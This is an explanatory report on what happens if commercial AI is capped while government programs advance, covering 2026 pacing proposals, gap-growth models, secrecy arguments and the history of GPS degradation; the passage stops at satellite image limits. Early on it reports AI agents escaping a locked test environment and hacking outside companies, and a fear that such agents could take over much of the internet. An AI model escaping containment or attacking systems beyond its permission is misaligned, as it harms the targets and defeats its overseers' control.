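# What happens when public AI is capped while state programs keep advancing

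## Public and state tiers of capability, and what a commercial ceiling would limit

A commercial ceiling on artificial intelligence is a legal or agreed limit on how capable the AI that companies build or sell may be. No country has a lasting one, but in 2026 several of the companies that would have to obey such a limit asked governments for something close to it. Their proposals revived an old problem in the control of technology, because a rule for companies does not necessarily bind armies and intelligence services. If commercial AI stopped improving while government programs kept advancing, journalists, academic scientists and most legislators could not examine the strongest systems in the world. Outsiders might not even be able to estimate how far ahead those systems were.

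### The 2026 calls to pace AI, and the replies

Proposals to slow AI go back at least to 2023, but in 2026 they began to come from different people. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traced the shift to a series of company disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On July 21, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

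A week later, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet call for a slowdown. They argued that each company and each country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is directly relevant to state programs.

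On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI progress to slow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace anyone's ability to control the result. Second, the July break-ins worried him because he thought a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree, with government support, to limit the rate of progress, and that democracies then seek terms with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should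 not police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

President Trump rejected the slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to a view of AI as a contest with China that the United States keeps winning by regulating little. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused US organizations of fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow its own development, according to *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White). Instead of a slowdown, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting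 optimism and self-policing.

On November 30, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and bar them from crossing set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. Congress had passed nothing by early December.

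*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not cover a military laboratory run by Amodei's own government. Whether any bill or treaty would cover such a laboratory is a separate legal question.

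### Public tier, state tier and hidden gap

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so the term is awkward to write into law. A statute might name an amount of computing power used in training, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that such criteria may quickly go out of date, and suggested regulating the large businesses that build the strongest models. That approach avoids outdated criteria, but it does not cover a government laboratory with an equally strong model.

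The public tier is the capability that anyone can buy, download or study. It includes open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A US-only ceiling would therefore limit what American companies offer without capping the public tier, because users could still download any model that foreign developers published.

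The state tier is the capability available to military, intelligence and other government programs. When it exceeds the public tier by an amount the public does not know, the difference is a hidden gap. If a defense ministry announced that it had a model one year ahead of anything on sale, and let independent testers confirm it, the gap would not be hidden.

Internal models, which a company has built and uses but has not released, are above the public tier, but they belong to the state tier only if a government can use them. VandeHei and Allen relayed reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If those employees are right, companies already have capabilities that the public cannot use, and a government could move ahead of the public just by getting access to them, without a research program of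 its own.

### Release caps and training caps

The phrase "limit on commercial AI" covers two policies. A release cap limits what a company may offer customers but still lets it build stronger models. A training cap limits what a company may build, even for its own use.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced something like a release cap in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and split the model into restricted tiers after officials found that its capabilities resembled those behind an earlier suspension of two Anthropic models. The restrictions kept the model from customers but not from OpenAI itself.

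There is no equally good example of a training cap, since no government has imposed one. The nearest is a delay that Anthropic imposed on itself. To give its safety and security work more time, it moved the pre-training of its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) from November to January at the earliest, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the delay, nobody inside or outside the company could use the next model because it did not exist yet. A few weeks' delay is much less restrictive than a ceiling, and Amodei presents his company's steps as experiments. But he wants the law to let authorities block internal training as well as releases, which would make a real training cap possible.

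Some commitments and proposals set no ceiling on what models can do. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for the first 14 days on research that would make later models more capable, although safety and security staff may use it at once. That limits one use of the model and delays its successor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan to require government testing before release. Under the plan, testers could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the tests ran late. Such a rule would give officials an early look at every frontier model.

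The two caps affect the state tier differently. Under a release cap, companies keep improving their internal models, perhaps with less money from customers, and a government with access to those models benefits at little extra cost. The gap between public and state capability opens on the first day and widens with each new internal model. A training cap stops companies from building those stronger models, so a government that wanted to stay ahead would have to gather its own chips, data and researchers, or exempt companies working under government contract. With such an exemption, the same company could be capped in its commercial work but not in its government work.

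The caps also differ in who would know what the most advanced models can do. Under a release cap, thousands of company employees would still work with the strongest models, and people in that position signed the July letter. If a training cap came with a secret government program, only officials and contractors would know about the frontier, and the law would forbid them to discuss it.

### Three routes to a stronger state tier

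A state can build its own AI, with government staff on government computers. This route exposes the work least to outsiders, but it is the slowest for a country where private companies have the best researchers and the largest data centers. The closest public example in the United States is the Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, under which the Department of Energy is to develop AI models for science using its national laboratories' computers and data, though it also relies on private partners.

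A state can also pay contractors to build AI to its specifications, as governments have long done for aircraft and satellites. The contractor brings commercial skill, and the product may never have a public version to compare it with.

A state's quickest route to greater capability is privileged access to a company's unreleased model. Officials who test a model for a few weeks learn what it can do, but the state tier rises in a lasting way only if an agency runs the model in its own operations. Access can also lapse. White reported that Anthropic chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, which left British officials unable to examine it early. A government could instead compel access by law or steal the model's parameters. Amodei's reasons for delaying the next model included protecting the parameters more tightly.

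Citizens face different problems depending on whether a state program belongs to their own government or to a rival. A court or legislature can in principle force its own government to disclose a program, but a rival's program can be uncovered only through intelligence gathering, whose results are usually secret too. A ceiling in one country also doesn't limit a rival's programs. Parekh relayed Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A training cap lasting longer than that could put China's state tier above anything in the United States, unless the US government continued training on its own. Officials could then defend a secret American program as a response to a secret Chinese one, and the public couldn't check either claim.

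### How to express a gap

One way to measure the gap between the best public and state models is as a ratio on some scale of capability. A convenient scale is time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. If the best public model had a time horizon of 10 hours and the best state model one of 40, the ratio would be 4. The ratio depends heavily on the choice of scale. For example, two models that score 90 and 95 percent on a test differ by a factor of about 1.06 in right answers but by a factor of 2 in errors.

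A gap can also be a lead in months or years, the time the public tier needs to reach the level where the state tier stands today. Steady growth allows a conversion between the two. If public capability doubles every *d* months and the ratio is *R*, the lead is

*L* = *d* × log₂ *R*.

With a doubling time of 4 months and a state-to-public ratio of 4, the state is 8 months ahead. This formula fails under a ceiling, because a public tier that has stopped growing never catches up, so the forward-looking lead has no finite value. The lead can still be measured backward, as the time since the state tier passed the level at which the public tier is capped.

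The last way is to list what only one side can do. Anthropic disclosed on November 30 that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. Experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to set up an emergency review group, VandeHei and Allen reported. One such ability can matter more than a large ratio, because a state that could secretly read other people's messages would have a decisive advantage even if its model were only slightly better on average. But outsiders can list only the abilities that somebody has disclosed, as Anthropic did here.

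### Classification, declassification and clearance

Governments usually keep a state tier hidden by classifying it. An official decides that disclosing certain information would damage national security and marks it with a level, which in the United States is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Passing it to an unauthorized person can then be a crime. A company may reveal its own trade secrets whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with the encryption attack, but a contractor may not reveal classified work, even work it did itself.

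Clearance is the government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see classified material up to a given level. To see a particular file, the person must also need the information for their job. A cleared outsider is a scientist or auditor from outside government who has a clearance. They can examine a secret program but often cannot tell the public what they found.

Declassification, the decision to lift the restriction, may follow a review, a request or the passage of time. In the United States, the usual period for records of lasting value is 25 years, with exemptions. AI models go out of date in months, so the public could learn the true size of a gap between state and public AI too late to use that knowledge in any decision about it.

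### Why the evidence is indirect

There has never been a lasting ceiling on commercial AI, so there is no direct evidence of how far state programs would pull ahead under one. Even if a ceiling were imposed, the gap would be hard to measure because the state programs' capabilities would be classified. Researchers can model how fast the gap should grow, but the results depend on assumptions about money, talent and leaks. Past limits on civilian GPS, satellite images and encryption are the most similar in form, though none of those technologies could help build its own successor. Histories of secret research document real leads, mostly ones that governments later agreed to reveal, so leads that are still secret are missing. Outside estimates and leaks cover some of those, but nobody can measure their errors until the files are opened. Statistical studies of secrecy include many more cases,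 nearly all of them far smaller than a frontier model. The AI events of 2026 involve the right technology but cover months rather than years. Legal texts specify who must obey a limit and who may inspect a secret program, but they don't show what officials would do.

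## Theory of how fast a gap would grow

Once commercial AI is capped, public systems stop improving, so the size of the gap depends on how fast a government program can improve on its own. A short growth model of this dependence cannot forecast what any real agency will do, but it helps identify which facts about a state program matter most and how quickly outsiders would lose track of how capable it is.

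### A growth model with a flat public tier

Let the public tier stay at a ceiling *C*, and let the state tier start at *S*₀ and double every *d* months. After *t* months the state tier stands at

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

and the gap, expressed as a ratio, is *S*(*t*)/*C*. At a ratio of 1 the two tiers are level, and below 1 the state is behind.

Time horizon can serve as the unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing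 roughly tenfold a year. The examples here set *C* at 27 hours, as if a ceiling had frozen the public tier there.

If a government caps public releases but can still use every internal model that companies keep building, the state tier starts at 27 hours and grows at the pace public models kept before the cap. It reaches about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, after one year and passes 2,700 hours, more than a working year, after two.

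A government that builds alone does worse. If it starts six months behind, at 8.5 hours, and doubles every 7.2 months, half as fast as the companies did, it reaches the ceiling after 12 months and about 86 hours after 24 months. Its own model is worse than commercial models for the whole first year, so a sensible agency would buy those while it waited. The gap would stay at zero for a year and then open without any outward sign.

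The state tier stays flat if a training cap also binds the government's contractors and its agencies cannot build frontier models themselves. The state would still keep a constant advantage of about 1.8 times if companies already had internal models three months ahead of their released ones when the cap took effect, and agencies could go on using them.

State time horizon in hours, against a public ceiling of 27 hours:

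| Months after the ceiling | Release cap, full state access | State builds alone | Training cap binds the state too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 8.5 | 27 |
| 6 | 86 | 15 | 27 |
| 12 | 272 | 27 | 27 |
| 18 | 864 | 48 | 27 |
| 24 | 2,743 | 86 | 27 |

For a state that starts behind, the time needed to reach the ceiling has a simple form. If the state lags by *L* months at the old public pace, it draws level after

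*T* = *L* × (*d* of the state ÷ *d* of the public tier before the ceiling).

In this formula, the time a program takes to reach the ceiling depends only on its lag and relative speed, not on the ceiling's height. A program that starts a year behind and moves at a third of the old public pace needs three years. Any program that keeps growing will eventually pass a fixed ceiling.

Several of the 2026 proposals would slow the public tier without freezing it, so the gap would grow more slowly. If public models still doubled every 7.2 months while a state with full access doubled every 3.6, the ratio between them after a year would be about 3.2, compared with 10 under a frozen ceiling. A state program that started behind and improved no faster than the slowed public tier would never overtake it.

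### Assumptions that drive the results

Because *d* is in the exponent, small errors in it compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent change in *d* would still move the one-year ratio under full access from 10 to as low as 8 or as high as 13.

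The horizons themselves are less certain. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the public ceiling between 12 and 62 hours. Such an error hardly affects the gap, because it raises or lowers both tiers together and leaves their ratio unchanged.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the recent pace will last. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its original data gave a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025. At that slower pace, the state's one-year advantage under full access would be 3.3 times. An early 2026 LessWrong forum post, *METR time horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable part of computing budgets. The November figure from Kinniment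 and colleagues was still tenfold a year.

Growth could also speed up, because AI now does part of the work of AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). These AI Futures Project forecasters moved up their expected date for AI that can replace a company's human researchers to 2027. If growth does speed up, a constant doubling time will underestimate the gap. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, the ratio would be 14 instead of 10 after 12 months, and about 1,400 instead of 100 after 24 months. The formula gives an infinite ratio at 36 months, so no real program could follow it for long, but it shows why the second year of a ceiling is much harder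 to predict than the first.

Outsiders would know *C*, because the law would set it, but they would have to guess *S*₀ and *d*. If they were sure that the state had started level and that its doubling time was between 3.6 and 7.2 months, they could place the ratio between 3.2 and 10 after one year, and between 10 and 100 after two. Their uncertainty would grow exponentially along with the gap, even if all their information were accurate.

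### Software time horizons and military value

A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean ten times the capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examines results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and plots how difficult each task is for AI against how long it takes a person. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, equal multiples of time match equal steps in difficulty fairly well. Whether this holds between 27 and 270 hours is mostly a guess, because as of January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

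The tasks also favor work that a computer can grade. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from the research group Epoch AI, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Progress has been slower on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

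*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolated horizon at 80 percent success was 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had implied. If that is typical, a gap in practical ability would open more slowly than the table suggests.

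Military work widens the difference further, because a 50 percent success rate is useless for many of its tasks. If failures occurred at a constant rate during a task, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Searching an adversary's software for flaws tolerates failure, since an agent can try thousands of times and test each result, but identifying a target or advising a commander in a crisis does not. Software time horizon is therefore a fair guide to offensive cyber capability but a poor one to most other military capabilities, which also depend on sensors, weapons, supplies and how the opponent adapts.

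### What slows a state program

In the example of a state with full access, companies keep up their old pace, but a release cap would make that pace hard to pay for. Companies couldn't sell models above the ceiling. Their competitors, including developers of open-weight models, would soon reach it too, and prices would fall toward the cost of running the computers. To keep internal models doubling every 3.6 months, a government would have to replace the lost revenue. A training cap would cut research spending much more, but it would also leave idle chips that a state program could buy or requisition.

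Talent is harder to requisition because many AI researchers want to publish, change employers and discuss their work, and in the United States clearance rules exclude most foreign nationals. But a cap could also make recruitment easier for the state program. If it had the only models above the ceiling, researchers who wanted to work on such models would have to join it.

Published ideas matter because a program that cannot read other people's results has to repeat their experiments. If half of the public tier's progress came from more computing power and half from better methods, a state program that matched the growth in computing but discovered no new methods would double every 7.2 months, the pace in the table for a state that builds alone. Companies think their methods are worth protecting. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),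 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The open literature already lacks much of what a state program would want, so a government without access to the companies would start at a disadvantage.

### Kantrowitz's argument that secrecy weakens the secret program

Secrecy may slow a program from within, whatever its budget. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth engineering professor and former head of a large industrial laboratory, argued this about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry. He accepted that openness also informs adversaries, but claimed that a democracy gains more from it than they do.

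Kantrowitz started from the philosopher Karl Popper's description of science as trial and the elimination of error, and argued that secrecy damages both. A really new idea rarely wins a hearing inside a hierarchy, so its inventor usually has to persuade outsiders first, which is difficult in a secret project. Kantrowitz also distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anybody powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and meetings. In a classified project, the dispute becomes a political battle, and the stronger side wins whether or not it is right.

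He thought secrecy did the most damage where an advance required research and invention, and less where planners could plan the steps in advance. Frontier AI involves both kinds of progress. Developers have been able to predict fairly well how performance improves with more computing power and data, so secrecy should do little harm to a program that mainly builds larger data centers. It should do much more harm to a program that needs new training methods.

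Kantrowitz also allowed an exception for emergencies. In his view, the abuse of secrecy for personal advancement takes time to spread from person to person through an organization, so a new one, like the scientific agencies of the Second World War, can keep secrets for a while without decaying. He did not say how long. If this period lasted even two years, a new AI program with full access could build up the hundredfold lead in the table in that time.

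Kantrowitz's best evidence comes from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research on codes because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure, or produce codes that even the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz reasoned that the NSA must therefore expect foreign secret programs to miss things that a handful of open mathematicians would find, and he asked why the NSA would not miss things too. The inference is clever but indirect. Inman may simply have thought foreign agencies less competent than his own, and it would take historical evidence to establish how far ahead the NSA's cryptographers were. Kantrowitz also argued that technology had advanced fastest in the most open societies, but this is weak evidence because the pattern has many possible explanations.

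Stealth aircraft are a counterexample to the strongest reading of Kantrowitz's thesis, that secret peacetime programs cannot make large advances. The United States developed them secretly in peacetime, and *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls them a prime example of the country fielding a new technology "with decisive results". This one success does not show how well secret programs do on average, because secret failures are less likely to become famous.

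People in a secret program can read everything that outsiders publish without revealing their own work. The NSA's staff, for example, could study the papers of mathematicians who published openly but had no access to the agency's research. A secret program can therefore waste much of its own effort and still stay ahead, as long as the open literature keeps supplying ideas.

This advantage depends on open research continuing, which a commercial ceiling might prevent. Suppose open research gives anyone who reads it two doublings a year and a secret program adds one more. The state then makes three doublings a year while open research continues. If a training cap ended open research at the frontier, the state would make only one doubling a year, reaching 2 times the ceiling after one year and 4 times after two. So Kantrowitz and his critics should both expect a training cap to slow the state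 tier. A release cap would slow it less, because companies could keep passing their results to officials in private.

Kantrowitz's own remedy was "uncoupled open programs," cheap unclassified research unconnected to the secret projects. He wanted one for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program of the 1980s. Research on how an attacker might defeat the system was secret, so public debate had become a dispute between experts interpreting information that nobody else could see. Under a ceiling on public AI, researchers in an uncoupled program could study models only up to the ceiling. The state systems above it would matter most, and the researchers would know the least about them.

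### Asset gain under an equal ceiling

Two organizations with the same model can differ in capability. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines asset gain as the increase in capability from combining a model with special assets that its developers and testers do not have. Governments hold many such assets, including expertise in nuclear physics or stealth technology, sensors and other specialized hardware, and classified data such as undisclosed software flaws or research on dangerous pathogens. A government can also let a model practice attacks on a realistic simulated network that no company may use.

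In the growth model, asset gain multiplies the state tier by a factor *A*. Even if the same training cap fully binds both sides, the state leads by a factor of *A* from the first day. If *A* were 2, that lead would equal 3.6 months of progress at the old public pace. If the state tier is also growing, *A* multiplies whatever lead it has built up.

Nobody outside government can say how large *A* is. Goemans and colleagues note that the restrictions on these assets make the gain very hard to estimate, though they cite earlier research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. That figure cannot be used directly as *A*, because training compute and time horizon are different scales. *A* must also vary greatly by task. A store of undisclosed software flaws, for example, could make a cyberattack far more effective but do nothing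 for logistics. If a company tested its model without such assets before release, a regulator who relied on those tests would underestimate what a government could do with the model.

### The AI Futures Project's pacing proposals

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains the most detailed designs for an American limit. It appeared in August 2026, about a week after the open letter from AI company employees, and sets out four options.

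The simplest cap is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. This would cap training, but a defense agency is also an outside customer, so it could keep using the most capable models allowed and combining them with its own assets.

A looser option would reserve perhaps 70 percent of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, and auditors inside the company would check the split. Companies would have to publish most of the code and results from their safety research. The project reasons that a company has little motive to disguise ordinary product research as safety work if its competitors can read the results. Public AI would keep advancing under this rule, but more slowly.

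The option most directly relevant to hidden gaps would allow companies to do AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The project expects this to produce a "negative internal-public gap", in which the public gets each model before its developer uses it to build the next one, although the restriction would not require companies to release anything. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model has less than a fifth of the newest model's time horizon, so the restriction would slow companies' research considerably. If the law covered only companies, a government laboratory with access to the newest model could use it for research at once and gain the acceleration that the companies had given up.

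The most ambitious option is a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law might require that estimate to stay below 1 percent a month. The project considers this the best system if a government runs it well, but warns that the estimates are subjective and officials could skew them to punish a company they disliked. Officials could also favor a company that worked on a secret program.

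All four options face the objection that China would not stop. The project estimates that the raw American lead is about 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of its progress depends on American models and algorithms. By the formula for a lagging program, China alone would therefore move at between one third and two thirds of the old American pace. With a six-month lead, the pace would be half the old American one, and the results match those in the table for a state that builds alone. China would reach the American ceiling after a year and about three times that level a year later. A secret American program with the same lag and speed would only keep level with China.

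### Whether a US limit also slows rivals who copy

The longer catch-up time depends on the claim that slowing American companies also slows their imitators. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, and can adopt published or stolen American algorithms. If American companies stop advancing, Chinese developers eventually have nothing new from them to copy.

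The difficulty is the word "eventually". On the day of a halt, 4 to 8 months of American progress would still be waiting for imitators, and they could go on copying it at nearly full speed. To allow for this, suppose that a rival's own research moves at a fraction *a* of the old American pace, and that copying adds to it in proportion to the distance still left to cover. If the lag *L* was steady before the halt, the time to catch up is

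*T* = *L* × ln(1/*a*) ÷ (1 − *a*).

A rival that hardly copies (*a* close to 1) catches up in *L* months. A rival that is six months behind and gets half of its progress from copying needs a little over eight months. With the same lag, China would need a full year only if *a* were about 0.2, meaning that four fifths of its recent progress came from copying. The benefit to the United States would then be large, because China's capability would double only every 18 months after it caught up, and a year later it would be just 1.6 times the ceiling.

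So the claim is right about the direction, but the one-year estimate depends on a great deal of copying, and the AI Futures Project supports it with a judgment about China's progress, not a measurement. Some evidence suggests that trailing developers have other ways to catch up. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while it worked. Trailing developers could still use this method during an American halt, although its benefits are limited and it uses more computing power for every task.

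Some of the project's own measures would also help imitators. Chinese developers could read the safety research that American companies had to publish, and the project assumes in its calculations that this would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing power would. For the same reason, it hesitates to recommend that the United States publish all its AI research without an international agreement.

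How fast the gap grows also depends on whether the cap applies to release or training. A release cap would keep imitators from distilling the newest models, but those models could still be stolen, and the project says that American companies are far from secure against government hackers. Under a training cap, the companies would have no new models for hackers to steal. If the US government kept training in secret, its laboratories would become the target. Good security there would slow China while the American state program advanced. If security were poor, Chinese spies could copy the secret models, much as they might have copied commercial ones, and both governments would advance while the American public remained limited to capped models.

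## Natural experiments with numerical ceilings on GPS, satellite images and encryption

Outside AI, the United States has tried versions of the growth model's fixed ceiling at least three times. Between the 1970s and the 2020s, it set numerical limits on the precision of civilian satellite positioning, the sharpness of commercial satellite images, and the length of keys in exported encryption software. None of these limits applied to its own armed forces and intelligence agencies. These are natural experiments only in a loose sense. Officials imposed the ceilings for their own reasons and outsiders could watch the results, but nobody could observe the same technologies without the ceilings, so deciding what caused each outcome is partly a matter of judgment.

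### The deliberate error in civilian GPS

Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast the time and their orbits, and a receiver calculates its position from how long signals from several satellites take to arrive. The Department of Defense built the system and broadcast two codes, an open one for anyone and an encrypted one for its own receivers. On March 25, 1990, it began deliberately degrading the open signal, a policy known as selective availability.

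*GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a US government briefing paper from 2000, describes two methods of making civilian GPS less accurate. The satellites shifted their clock signals by small, constantly changing amounts, and they broadcast slightly false data about their orbits. The changes followed a code, so military receivers with the right keys could remove them. They also varied so that civilians could not quickly average them out.

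The ceiling was 100 meters, meaning that a civilian receiver would be within 100 meters of its true position 95 percent of the time. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study by a committee that advised the government on the system's future, shows where this figure came from. The deliberate error typically put the measured distance to each satellite off by 24 meters. All other causes together, mainly delays in the upper atmosphere, contributed about 8.1 meters. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total was

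√(24.0² + 8.1²) ≈ 25.3 meters.

The usual arrangement of satellites doubles this error when a receiver converts distances into a horizontal position, and the 95 percent radius is about twice the typical error. An error of 25.3 meters therefore gives a radius of about 101 meters. Without the deliberate part of the error, the radius would be about 32 meters.

The military's specified accuracy was 21 meters. By these figures, a civilian receiver's error was about 4.8 times a military receiver's with the degradation and about 1.5 times without it, so the policy created most of the gap. The military's real accuracy was less certain, since the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* put it at better than 10 meters.

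### How differential correction got around the limit

Civilians overcame the degradation without breaking any code. An operator places a receiver at a point whose exact position is known from a survey. The receiver compares its measured distance to each satellite with the distance calculated from that position. The difference is the error at that moment, whether the atmosphere or the Pentagon caused it. The operator broadcasts the corrections by radio, and nearby users apply them to their own measurements.

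The degradation did make this technique, known as differential GPS, more expensive, because the deliberate error kept changing and corrections soon went out of date. The National Research Council calculated how quickly the error in an old correction grows, using a typical acceleration *a* of 0.004 meters per second squared in the measured distance. The error grows as ½*at*², so it reaches 0.2 meters after 10 seconds. Without selective availability, an operator could keep the same accuracy by updating the correction every 22 minutes.

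The National Research Council found that by 1995 differential services still achieved accuracies approaching 1 meter in the United States and most populated parts of the world. Private companies ran some of these services, and the Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army Corps of Engineers were planning others that would together cover the whole country. Some parts of the government were therefore paying to remove an error that another part was adding. The Los Angeles Times reported that commercial users complained such services cost them billions of dollars a year, though these users were lobbying for a better signal and had reason to give a high figure.

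The Department of Defense replied that enemies were much more likely to use the plain civilian signal, which took less skill, and that US forces could jam or destroy differential stations in a war. The National Research Council committee thought that anyone able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also manage a differential station, which was small, hard to detect and quick to install. Russia's GLONASS satellites also broadcast a civilian signal without deliberate errors. The committee concluded that relying on selective availability was "a strategy that will ultimately fail". It was judging what enemies could do, and did not show that any were already doing it.

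The limit also caused trouble for American forces. In September 1990, six months after introducing it, the government set the deliberate error to zero for the Gulf War and did not restore it until the following July. The National Research Council attributes such suspensions to a shortage of military receivers in the field. A state that caps the public version of a technology may find that its own employees depend on that version.

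### The switch-off of May 2000

On May 1, 2000, Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that the degradation would end at midnight. Anybody with a receiver at a known location could measure the effect. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares two 24-hour records from a reference station in Erlanger, Kentucky. On May 1, 95 percent of its position readings fell within a radius of 45.0 meters. On May 3, 95 percent fell within 6.3 meters, about a sevenfold improvement. These are not typical consumer figures, because the station had a better receiver than most civilians, one that could correct for the upper atmosphere. But the before-and-after comparison is very clean, because the same equipment made both records, only two days apart. Stations from Antarctica to Siberia recorded the change at the same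 moment, and it took only a minute or two.

In the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said the government had always intended to end the policy once it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without affecting everyone else. The final convincing test of that ability took place around February 2000. When a reporter asked about pressure from foreign satellite systems, James Baker, head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), answered that they were "not really a driver".

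Baker's answer may understate the pressure. Five years earlier, the National Research Council had argued that ending the degradation might discourage other countries from building rival systems, and a 1996 presidential directive had promised to end it by 2006. Most plausibly, workarounds and civilian demand made the ceiling hard to defend, and the new jamming methods let the military give it up early. In 2007, the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to its page on *Selective Availability*.

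### Resolution limits on commercial satellite images

Regulators express the sharpness of a satellite image as the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image. Halving that width quadruples the number of pixels for the same area, so an image at 0.25 meters has 16 times as many pixels as one at 1 meter.

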